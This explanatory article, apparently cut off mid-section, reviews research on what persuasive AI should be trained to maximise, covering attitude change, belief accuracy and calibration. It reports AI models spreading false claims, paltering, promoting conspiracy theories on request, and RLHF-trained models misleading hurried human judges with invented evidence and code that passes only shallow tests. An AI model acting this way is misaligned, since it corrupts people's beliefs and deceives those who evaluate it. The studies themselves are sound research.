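# Alternatives to attitude change as a training target for persuasive AI

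## How AI is optimized for attitude change, and why people look for another target

Persuasive AI is software that an operator sets up to change what people think or do. Nearly all of it now runs on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to write replies. Usually, a person gives an opinion, the system answers, and the two go back and forth for several minutes. The recipient is the person the operator hopes to influence.

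Researchers mostly judge persuasive AI by attitude change, which is how much a person's stated agreement with a position shifts from before a message to after it. Suppose a woman rates her agreement with building more onshore wind farms at 40 out of 100, chats with a system that argues for them, and then rates it at 55. Her attitude change is 15 points. The measure is probably popular mostly because it is cheap and quick and works for any topic on which people can state an opinion. It doesn't show whether 55 is a better-supported answer than 40, whether she learned anything, or whether she would mind if she knew how the system chose its words.

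Measuring attitude change does little harm when the measure only describes what happened in a conversation. Problems start when attitude change becomes an optimization target, the measured quantity that training or message selection is meant to increase. The process then favors whatever raises that quantity, and preserves qualities the measure leaves out, such as truth, only by chance.

### Targets, reward models and picking the best reply

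The simplest way for a developer to push a language model toward a target is with a prompt, a written instruction such as "use plenty of facts". Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on examples of the wanted behaviour. The developer can also leave the model as it is and filter what it writes.

The filter needs some way to tell a persuasive reply from a weak one before anybody has read it. Measuring attitude change properly takes a live person and a whole conversation, so a system that must choose at every turn cannot run a fresh experiment on each draft. Developers therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts a target's value for a candidate message and stands in for new human measurements. At each turn the procedure runs like this:

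1. The language model writes *k* different replies to the conversation so far.
2. The reward model gives each reply a score, its forecast of how far that reply would move the recipient.
3. The system sends the reply with the highest score and throws the others away.

In symbols, if $h$ is the conversation so far, $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are the candidates and $R$ is the reward model, the recipient sees

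$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{i \le k} R(h, r_i).$$

With $k = 1$ this is an ordinary chatbot. A larger $k$ pushes replies harder toward the target, with diminishing returns. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 candidates averages about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 only about 1.9. Selection also gains nothing when the candidates are all alike, or when the reward model's scores have little to do with how people react.

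### The Levers study

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tried this procedure on real people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (the Levers study), published in *Science*. They had 19 language models argue with 76,977 participants about 707 political issues, then checked 466,769 factual claims the models made.

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited UK adults between December 2024 and May 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total but only 42,357 different people, because some joined more than one. Each participant rated a political stance from 0 to 100 on three questions and explained the rating in writing. Most then talked with a model instructed to persuade them, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone answered the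 same questions again. The persuasive effect is the average final attitude in the treatment group minus the average in the control group, which removes any change caused by answering the questions twice. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the conversations averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes.

The first experiment also supplied training data. The researchers fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of its most persuasive dialogues, hoping that the models would copy what had worked. Separately, they trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, which predicted from the conversation so far how much the recipient's attitude would change. The system used these predictions to pick the best of 12 candidate replies at each turn in the second experiment, and the best of 20 in the third.

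The clearest comparison comes from the second experiment, which used two open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Because the models are open, the researchers could give both the same general conversational training, or "chat-tuning", and then add fine-tuning, reward-model selection, both or neither. Selection by the reward model added 2.32 percentage points of persuasion to a baseline of 7.3, a gain of roughly a third. Fine-tuning on the persuasive dialogues added 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. In the July 2025 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues put the smaller Llama's improvement at about 6 to 9 points, enough to match the much larger and more expensive GPT-4o of August 2024.

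Commercial models gained far less. Selecting the best of 12 replies produced no measurable gain, and selecting the best of 20 added 0.80 points. The researchers suspect that these models write more uniform replies, so the reward model has little to choose between. They also regard their results as a lower bound, because the system only compared replies written under the same prompt, and replies using different strategies would vary more.

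### What happened to accuracy

Selecting for persuasion with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims in the Llama models' conversations by 2.22 percentage points, while fine-tuning raised it by 4.89 points. A developer who looked only at attitude change would therefore keep the reward model and discard the fine-tuning, unaware that fine-tuning had improved accuracy.

A 2.22-point drop in accuracy would be a weak reason on its own to abandon a target, but the study also found larger drops. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. These differences came from OpenAI's own training, and nobody outside the company knows what that training rewarded. The combinations of model, prompt and training that Hackenburg and colleagues expected to persuade most had an average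 effect of 15.9 points, with 30.0% of claims inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 9.4 points and 16.0%.

These accuracy figures come from an automated check. GPT-4o extracted the claims, and a version of it with web search rated each one from 0 to 100. Claims rated above 50 counted as accurate, so "accurate" here means roughly "more right than wrong". On a sample, the ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, which is good enough to compare conditions.

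The evidence suggests that inaccuracy is more a byproduct of persuasion than a cause of it. When researchers told one version of the large Llama to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, and its persuasiveness, if anything, fell slightly (by 0.73 points, not a significant change). This is a weak test, because the instruction barely changed how much the model got wrong. But across all the conditions, too, a higher number of inaccurate claims did not go with more persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

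Persuasion was correlated with the number of factual claims a model made. Of eight prompting strategies, which included storytelling, appeals to moral values and patient listening, the most effective told the model to supply facts and evidence. It yielded 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Under the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others, and the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. A plausible explanation is that a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones.

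The number of claims cannot fully explain the reward model's effect, though. Across prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion, and selection added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models. If that slope carries over, the extra claims account for about a third of a point out of 2.32. The reward model was apparently selecting for something else too, and the score doesn't show what it was or whether recipients would have welcomed it.

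The study also found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained one month later. The reward model was trained on attitudes that people reported right after a conversation, so the training did not select for lasting effects.

### How persuasive AI is in 2026

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, compared commercial models with ordinary survey participants, the top tenth of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters (including four world champions) and professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. Its four experiments had 6,923 recipients. The models used the facts-and-evidence prompt that had produced the most attitude change in the Levers study, so the experiments began with a prompt already selected for attitude change.

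| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top tenth | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their average effect reached 9.7 points, but the AI's was still 4.1 points higher.

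Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Holding the AI to human length and speed cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12 and eliminated its lead over the coached debaters. This fits the Levers result on volume, although shorter messages differ from longer ones in more than the number of claims.

Talking with the AI also raised the average donation to Save the Children by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking with the canvassers. Recipients of a £1 bonus could donate any part of it.

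Whether recipients thought a persuader had lied or made things up was nearly unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about equally, so a system trained on attitude change gets about the same reward for a false claim as for a true one, and its audience does not correct it. This is a more serious problem for attitude change as a target than a direct reward for lying would be, because a direct reward would be easy to spot.

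In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the recipients, five to ten months after their conversations about political issues. Among those who answered, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations also disappeared. The models and issues differ from those in the Levers study, so these figures can't be combined with the one-month figures into a single curve, but most of the attitude change is evidently temporary.

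### The dispute over effects outside experiments

How much of this carries over to ordinary life is disputed. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more in many cases. In a copy of that article on The Good Men Project, David Rand, a senior author of the Levers study, adds that people must first engage with the bots. A campaign would have to attract voters to the bots, whereas experimenters pay participants to use them.

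Metronieuws' *Onderzoek* (2026), a Dutch news report, describes a Cambridge experiment on immigration in which two groups talked with an AI, a third watched a video of a human making the case, and a fourth watched a neutral video. The researchers found no significant difference between the AI conversations and the human video. They concluded that AI will not dominate campaigning for now, because traditional methods still reach large groups better. The result does not prove that the two are equal, and the news report gives too little detail to judge how large a difference the experiment could have missed. But the argument about reach does not depend on that result, because a video can play to millions of people who never asked for it, whereas a chatbot needs each person to start a conversation.

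The researchers who measured the large effects mostly accept this. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues call voluntary engagement a critical bottleneck, because the long, fact-heavy conversations that persuade best may be the hardest to bring about outside a paid survey. The 2026 study adds that, for mass persuasion, how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

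Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold two-way text conversations. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Repeated conversations might sustain effects that fade after a single one. Nobody has tested this yet, and it is probably the most important open question in the dispute. If repetition does little, an effect of 1.9 points after most of a year among paid participants suggests modest consequences for elections. If effects accumulate, the choice of training target matters a great deal, especially for systems that people consult daily.

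### Five other targets, and three questions for each

When attitude change is the target, a fifteen-point shift produced by manipulation also counts as much as one produced by good argument, though most people would want to keep the two apart. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, partly because a system instructed to change opinions will probably use a mixture of the two. They write that a manipulated person feels "played" and, on reflection, cannot make sense of her own motives.

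Some critics object to more than the choice of measure. Their process objection is that a message is illegitimate if someone chose it for its effect on the recipient and not for the reasons it gives. On this view, the best-of-12 procedure wrongs the recipient even when everything she reads is true, because the message was selected using a forecast of her reaction.

Researchers who want a better target have at least five candidates. The woman whose support for wind farms went from 40 to 55 shows how they differ:

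- Belief accuracy is how close a recipient's credences, the probabilities she gives to claims, are to the truth. Here the test would be her view of the facts behind the issue, such as what wind power costs compared with gas, and her support for wind farms would not enter the score.
- Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of all the claims to which she gives 70%, about 70% should turn out true.
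- Understanding shows in a transfer test, which asks her to apply what she learned to a problem that the system never taught her, for example what happens to electricity bills when the price of gas doubles.
- Robustness to counterargument is how much of the 15-point change remains after she hears the case against wind farms.
- Reflective endorsement is her informed approval, given afterwards, of having been influenced in this way.

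Three questions apply to each alternative target. Can anyone measure it cheaply and often enough to train a reward model? Can a system game it by raising the measured value without producing what the target is meant to represent? Does it address the process objection?

Attitude change is the benchmark for ease of measurement, since asking three survey questions before a conversation and the same three after it was enough to produce 56,283 training examples. Its resistance to gaming is mixed. Recipients might report agreement just to please the researchers, though the 2026 paper reasonably argues that such politeness would be unlikely to show up months later. But if operators use attitude change to measure whether the system made a good case, the system can game the measure with a flood of half-checked claims, and the experiments show that this works. The process objection applies fully to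 a system that selects messages for attitude change. A new target would change which effect the system selects for, but the system would still select by effect, and it is an open question whether that would answer the objection.

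## Accurate belief as the target

A system aimed at belief accuracy earns its reward when a conversation leaves the recipient's credences closer to the truth, whichever direction they had to move. To compute that reward, an evaluator needs a list of claims, the recipient's credence in each one before and after the conversation, and an answer key that marks each claim true (1) or false (0). If $p_i$ is her credence in claim $i$ beforehand, $q_i$ her credence afterwards and $t_i$ the entry in the key, then

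$$\text{gain} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(p_i - t_i)^2 - (q_i - t_i)^2\right].$$

The gain is positive when her total squared error has fallen. (Squared error is one of several proper scoring rules that could do this job.)

Suppose a planned wind farm would generate electricity more cheaply than a gas plant, and the woman who talked about wind farms gives this claim a credence of 0.5. If the conversation raises her credence to 0.8, her squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04. The system would be rewarded for this even if she ended the conversation less enthusiastic than she started.

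Where the answers are known, collecting this kind of data is about as easy as measuring attitude change. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-choice questions that mixed trivia, illusions and forecasts. During the quiz, they chatted with either another person or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was randomly assigned to steer them toward the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers picked the right answer 88.6% of the time when Claude argued for it, and the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for that. They were more accurate than people who took the quiz alone in the first case, and less accurate in the second.

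### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Checking only the system's statements, without measuring the recipient's credences, would take even less work, but it could miss false beliefs that accurate statements create. A seller who truthfully describes a house's new roof but never mentions the flooded cellar makes only accurate claims, yet leaves the buyer with a false picture of the house. Misleading people with true statements is known as paltering.

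Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults that tested how far attitude change and accurate belief can differ. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued, so that belief could rise or fall. A language model then argued either for the theory, which the researchers call "bunking", or against it (debunking), and the participant rated it again. An AI fact-checker classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so for nearly everyone, believing the theory more meant being less accurate.

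The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Debunking lowered belief by 12.1 points and bunking raised it by 13.6, but the difference in size is not statistically significant. If a theory is false and someone starts at the average rating of 55, debunking would cut their squared error from 0.30 to 0.18, and bunking would raise it to 0.47. A reward for attitude change would still be slightly higher for bunking.

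The second experiment, with 814 participants, used the ordinary GPT-4o. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference. The model argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers asked it to, and raised belief by 11.9 points, while debunking lowered it by 12.9 points.

Large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% in the bunking group. The averages were level because bunking produced more small shifts.

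Participants did not penalize the AI for misleading them. In the first experiment, they rated the bunking AI's arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking AI, and found it more informative and less adversarial. They judged the two about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after bunking (0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37). The second experiment gave similar ratings. One pooled analysis reports higher ratings for debunking, but this conflicts with the paper's abstract and discussion, so the ratings from the individual experiments are the safer evidence. Those ratings are a good reason not to substitute recipients' ratings for a measure of accuracy.

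Corrections worked well. After the bunking conversations, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before those conversations. The conditions were unusually favorable, though. Unlike people misled by a chatbot at home, participants received a correction within minutes that addressed exactly what they had just read and followed an admission of deception.

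The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, used four newer commercial models with their normal safeguards. The prompt gave them permission to invent evidence. When the researchers told them to argue for the theories, the results varied a great deal:

| Model | Conversations in which it tried (%) | False claims (%) | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 40.7 | +23.2 |
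| Grok 4 | 94 | 82.1 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 88.6 | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4 | 3.6 | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually ignored its instructions and argued against the theory. Among the three models that mostly complied, Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest share of false claims but moved people furthest from the truth. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but a developer who ranked these by claim accuracy would have wrongly judged Claude Opus 4.6 the least harmful.

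Participants in the same experiment wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. Debunking reduced the share who would publish a post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points, while bunking raised it by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model. Debunking made people more reluctant to spread a theory even when their private belief in it had not fallen, so a target based only on private credences would miss part of the conversation's effect.

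### An instruction to be accurate

In the third experiment, with 818 participants, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue only with accurate and truthful claims. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, the share of its claims that were false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and the rise in participants' belief shrank from 11.9 points to 4.55. When it argued against one, it still lowered belief by about 11 points.

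Part of the drop came from the 14.8% of bunking conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as prompted, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The paper attributes the overall drop largely to them, but rough arithmetic from its figures suggests that they explain a little under half. The rest came from weaker persuasion, since the model kept 64% of its earlier effect when it did argue for the theory with accurate claims.

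A remaining 64% is a lot for a model that had mostly stopped saying false things. In the other experiments, belief also rose in the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims, by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. The models selected suggestive facts, left out context and placed true statements side by side to imply something false.

The instruction restricted the material GPT-4o could use but didn't change its goal, which was still to move the participant toward a conclusion the researchers had assigned. A reward for belief accuracy would have changed that goal. Under that reward, a model told to promote a false theory scores best by disobeying and arguing against it, so the conversations in which GPT-4o did this would have counted as successes.

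### Rewarding what the listener ends up believing

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues trained a model on a reward of this kind in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). Their "belief misalignment" score measures how far a conversation moves a listener's beliefs toward or away from the facts. In one task, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller knows the truth about five features of the house, such as its size, and a language model estimates what the buyer believes about each.

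To check the belief misalignment score against human judgment, the researchers first asked 20 annotators to rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were. The score correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. People apparently judge deception more by what the listener ends up believing than by how many statements were false.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small Llama model to keep its misalignment score low in the house-selling task. It scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version, a reduction of 77.6%. Asking other models to be truthful worked less well, with scores of 0.33 for a Gemma model and 0.75 for a larger Llama, but this comparison is loose because the models differ. The training also lowered the seller's score for getting the buyer to come, from 0.53 to 0.40. The researchers describe this as no significant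 sacrifice, and the results vary enough that the true drop could be small.

So a developer can train on belief accuracy, at least in a small, made-up setting whose facts the researchers wrote down in advance. The buyer was also a language model, one not told to suspect the seller, and nobody has shown that the trained seller leaves real buyers better informed. A seller who has misled the buyer can also shrink the penalty by adding harmless small talk, because the formula divides the change in error by the number of messages the seller sends.

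### When the feedback can't see the truth

Most developers already train on human judgments of quality, but this may not produce accurate beliefs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and training pushes the model toward answers with high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this can make wrong answers more convincing without producing more right ones.

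Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, then hired people to judge the output, with three minutes per answer or ten per program. RLHF raised the judges' approval rate by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. When the story model was wrong, judges accepted its answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% afterwards. For faulty programs, the figure rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models cited invented or cherry-picked evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests a hurried judge would try. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often.

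The size of these effects is now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without any of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. With a newer model, full stories and some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that the original experiment provides little evidence of how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

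The critique is at least as informative as the original result for choosing a target. Training had little to reward except plausibility when neither the model nor its grader could see the facts, but much the same procedure made the model more accurate when both could see them. A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), suggests that the subtler problem remains. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF increased paltering by 57.8% while evaluators became more satisfied. The increases were only 7.9% and 4.1% on two other benchmarks, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

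### Swapping persuasion for truth

Reedi, Pourcel and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, argue that directly rewarding truth teaches a system to do well on the training questions and little else. In their experiment, two copies of a language model debate a question about a story, defending opposite answers, and a third copy that has not read the story picks the winner.

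The procedure evolves a pool of written debating strategies while the model itself stays fixed. The pool starts with 35 prompts in seven families, such as rationality, authority and deception. After each tournament, the procedure discards the weaker half and has the model write new variants of the survivors, for 20 generations. In the persuasion condition, a strategy scores when it convinces the judge, whichever side it argues. In the truth condition, two strategies score as a team when the judge picks the right answer. This in effect rewards accurate belief in the judge, which is a language model.

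Reedi and colleagues compared the gap between the judge's accuracy on training questions and on new ones under persuasion and under truth. The gap was smaller under persuasion in 10 of 12 combinations of model size and number of questions, by up to 13.94 percentage points. That largest difference comes from the smallest model with three training questions and three test questions. With 100 questions, the gap was smaller under persuasion by 0.6 points for the smallest model and 3.2 for the largest, but smaller under truth by 1.6 points for the middle one.

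A small gap means that performance on the training questions predicts performance on new ones, but both can be low. Persuasion often matched or beat truth on the test questions, so the result deserves attention. The most natural interpretation is that training with a truth reward overfits when there are only a handful of questions. The comparison is also less clean than the researchers suggest. The prompt for writing new strategies asked for persuasiveness in one condition and truth-seeking in the other, and strategies were selected individually in one condition and in pairs in the other.

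The result gives little support to attitude change as a target for a chatbot that talks to people with no opponent present. No human took part, and in a debate every persuasive strategy faces an opponent who argues the other side from the same text. Even with that opponent, deception strategies overtook rational ones in the last two generations of a run that the paper describes in detail. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimizing for persuasion alone.

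### Gaming the target by choosing the questions

Since the gain is a sum over a list of claims, whoever chooses the list has a large influence on the result. Suppose three claims about a planned wind farm are all true:

- A: it will lower local electricity bills.
- B: it will produce very little on still days.
- C: people in the nearest houses will hear it.

Before the conversation, the woman's credence is 0.4 in A and 0.8 in each of B and C. The system talks at length about savings and downplays the drawbacks. Afterwards, her credence is 0.9 in A and 0.5 in each of B and C.

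| Claim | Credence before | Credence after | Squared error before | Squared error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| All three | | | 0.44 | 0.51 |

Her squared error on A has fallen from 0.36 to 0.01, so an evaluator who asks only about A records a nearly perfect score. Across all three claims, however, her error has risen from 0.44 to 0.51. She is now much better informed about the benefit but worse informed about both drawbacks, and her support for the wind farm has probably gone up. An operator who wants to sell wind farms could get this result without lying, by training the AI on questions that are mostly about benefits.

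This can happen without anyone intending it. If the list contains only questions that are easy to settle, the system learns to spend the conversation on those, and the training target gives it no incentive to preserve the recipient's knowledge of anything else. The damage can also spread well beyond the topic. In the conspiracy experiments, bunking raised belief in other conspiracy theories that the conversation never mentioned. An evaluator would discover this only by asking about those theories.

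The obvious defense is to draw the questions at random from a large pool after the conversation ends, so the system cannot tailor its messages to the ones that will count. People with opposing views could each contribute to the pool. This makes gaming much harder, but someone still has to decide how much weight each question gets. If claim A counted three times as much as B or C, the weighted error in the example would fall from 1.16 to 0.53, and the same message would look like a clear improvement. No set of weights is neutral, because people disagree partly about how much the noise should count against the savings.

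### Accuracy through deference

A recipient can also become accurate by believing whatever the system tells her. Suppose the system is right about 95% of the claims it makes. If she believes every answer with complete confidence, her average squared error is 0.05, whereas someone who stays at 0.5 on everything has an error of 0.25. This looks like a great success during training. But if the operator then replaces the model or changes its instructions, and the new system is right only 30% of the time, her error rises to 0.70, nearly three times that of the person who stays at 0.5.

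The reward depends only on where her credences end up, so it is the same for an argument she could check as for a confident assertion she simply accepts. The confident assertion is easier to produce. Liu and colleagues analyzed the language of their quiz conversations and concluded that AI's advantage over human persuaders may come from expressing more conviction. Claude was more persuasive than the humans both when it steered people toward right answers and when it steered them toward wrong ones.

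The quiz can also measure deference. The score is how often people follow a persuader toward right answers minus how often they follow it toward wrong ones, in percentage points. A person who follows blindly scores zero, and one who always tells good advice from bad scores 100.

| Persuader | Followed to right answers (%) | Followed to wrong answers (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6 | 45.7 | 42.9 |
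| Paid humans | 85.1 | 35.4 | 49.8 |

Quiz takers were about seven points worse at telling good advice from bad when it came from Claude than when it came from the other persuader. The scores include questions that people could have answered correctly without help, so the difference between the two persuaders is more informative than either score alone.

Deference is often reasonable. Most people cannot check their doctor's reasoning and are better off trusting it, and someone who refused to believe a reliable system would needlessly stay ignorant. Deference becomes a problem when trust stops depending on reliability. Liu and colleagues found some protection against this. People followed Claude less as the quiz went on, which the researchers attribute to its unreliability becoming apparent. But Claude was arguing for the wrong answer about half the time, and users would have far less opportunity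 to notice if a system misled them once in fifty conversations. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, and that their trust grew even after conversations meant to mislead them.

A developer could train against deference by occasionally having the system argue for a wrong answer and rewarding the system only if recipients reject that answer. This requires deceiving people, so it needs their consent and a correction afterwards, as in the conspiracy experiments. It is practical in a study with paid volunteers but would be hard to justify in a product that people rely on for medical or financial questions.

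### Who supplies the answer key

Reliable answer keys exist mainly for narrow subjects. Trivia questions have recorded answers, programs pass or fail their tests, and events eventually settle forecasts. The historical and political claims that people argue about usually have no such record. Costello and colleagues used an AI with web search to rate 95,707 claims in their first three experiments, because human checkers could not have rated that many at a reasonable cost.

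The checker's occasional mistakes have little effect on an average over many claims, but they matter more when the checker supplies the training reward. Suppose the checker wrongly marks a false claim as true, and the recipient sensibly gives the claim a credence of 0.1. A system that persuades her to raise it to 0.9 earns a reward of 0.80, while her actual squared error rises from 0.01 to 0.81. Moving her from 0.5 to 0.9 on a claim correctly marked true would earn only 0.24. The reward is largest where the recipient and the checker disagree most, so training most strongly encourages persuasion in those cases, including the ones where the recipient is right and the checker is wrong.

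Some questions have no settled answer. Investigators still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which was one of the theories that participants chose in the conspiracy experiments. An answer key could give such a claim a probability of 0.4 instead of 0 or 1, but the reward would then measure agreement with whoever chose 0.4. Leaving the claim out avoids that problem, but then the reward doesn't constrain what the system says about it.

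The person who writes the answer key decides what counts as an improvement. If an operator fills it with claims that favor its own position and marks them all true, the gain rises whenever the recipient moves toward that position, and the system is again optimizing attitude change. Publishing the key would let outsiders catch this, as long as the operator withheld the test questions. Having an independent body write the key would help more, but recipients would have to trust that body, and people on opposite sides of a political dispute often trust different fact-checkers.

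## Calibrated belief and proper scoring rules

Many of the claims people argue about can't be checked yet, such as whether electricity will cost more next winter or whether a planned wind farm will open on time. The best anyone can do is give a probability. Calibrated belief is a target for such claims. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.7, the recipient should end the conversation thinking the claim is about 70% likely, and a system that persuades her it is certain has overshot.

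A single claim can't show whether she is calibrated, because it will turn out either true or false. An evaluator has to collect many claims, group those with similar credences, and compare each group's average credence with the share that came true. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert c_k - o_k \rvert,$$

where group $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $N$ claims, $c_k$ is its average credence and $o_k$ is the share that came true. If people give 0.7 to 100 claims and 60 come true, that group has a gap of 0.10.

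One recipient rarely answers enough questions to measure their calibration, so evaluators pool answers from many people, which can hide errors. Suppose supporters and opponents of wind power each assign a probability of 0.7 to 100 claims, and 90 of the supporters' claims turn out to be true but only 50 of the opponents' do. In total, 140 of the 200 claims are true, so the pooled group looks perfectly calibrated even though neither side is.

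### Scoring a single probability

A scoring rule gives each answer a score that can be used in training. The Brier score is the squared error from the previous section, $(q-t)^2$, where $q$ is the recipient's credence. Lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the recipient gave to what happened: $\ln q$ if the claim is true and $\ln(1-q)$ if it is false. It is never above zero, and higher is better.

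A scoring rule is proper if the true probability has the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other answer ties with it. Both rules are strictly proper. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the claim has probability $p$, her expected squared error is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term does not depend on her, so the error is smallest at $q = p$. Plain distance from the truth, $\lvert q-t \rvert$, is unsuitable because its expected value for a claim with probability 0.7 is $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is smallest when she is certain the claim is true. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that counting how often she lands on the right side of 0.5 is also unsuitable. That measure gives 0.51 and 0.99 the same score.

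Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.7, the recipient starts at 0.30, and the system can choose between two messages.

| Recipient's credence | Attitude change (points) | Expected squared error | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (no message) | 0 | 0.37 | −0.950 |
| 0.70 (measured message) | 40 | 0.21 | −0.611 |
| 0.95 (forceful message) | 65 | 0.2725 | −0.935 |

A system trained on attitude change sends the forceful message. Under either scoring rule, the measured one earns more.

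The log score punishes overshooting much more heavily than squared error does. The forceful message achieves about 60% of the possible improvement under squared error, but less than 5% under the log score. Under squared error, even complete certainty (0.30) would be better than leaving her alone, whereas the log score gives certainty an infinite penalty whenever the claim is false.

Squared error and the log score differ in how much they reward correcting different beliefs. Moving someone from 0.5 to 0.6 on a claim with probability 0.6 reduces expected squared error by 0.010, while correcting someone who gives a 5% probability to a one-in-a-thousand danger reduces it by only 0.002. Under the log score, the second correction earns more, with a gain of 0.046 compared with 0.020 for the first. A developer who cares about exaggerated fears of rare events should probably use the log score, since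 squared error rewards the system very little for correcting them.

### Calibrated but uninformed

Training directly on calibration would be a mistake, because a person can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. Paleka and colleagues describe a conclave with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one in a hundred succeeds. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. Her forecasts are more useful but worse calibrated, since 20% of her 10% forecasts came true.

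In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the average Brier score into three parts, which show what calibration leaves out. Write $\bar{o}$ for the base rate, the share of all claims that come true. If everyone in a group gives the same credence, then

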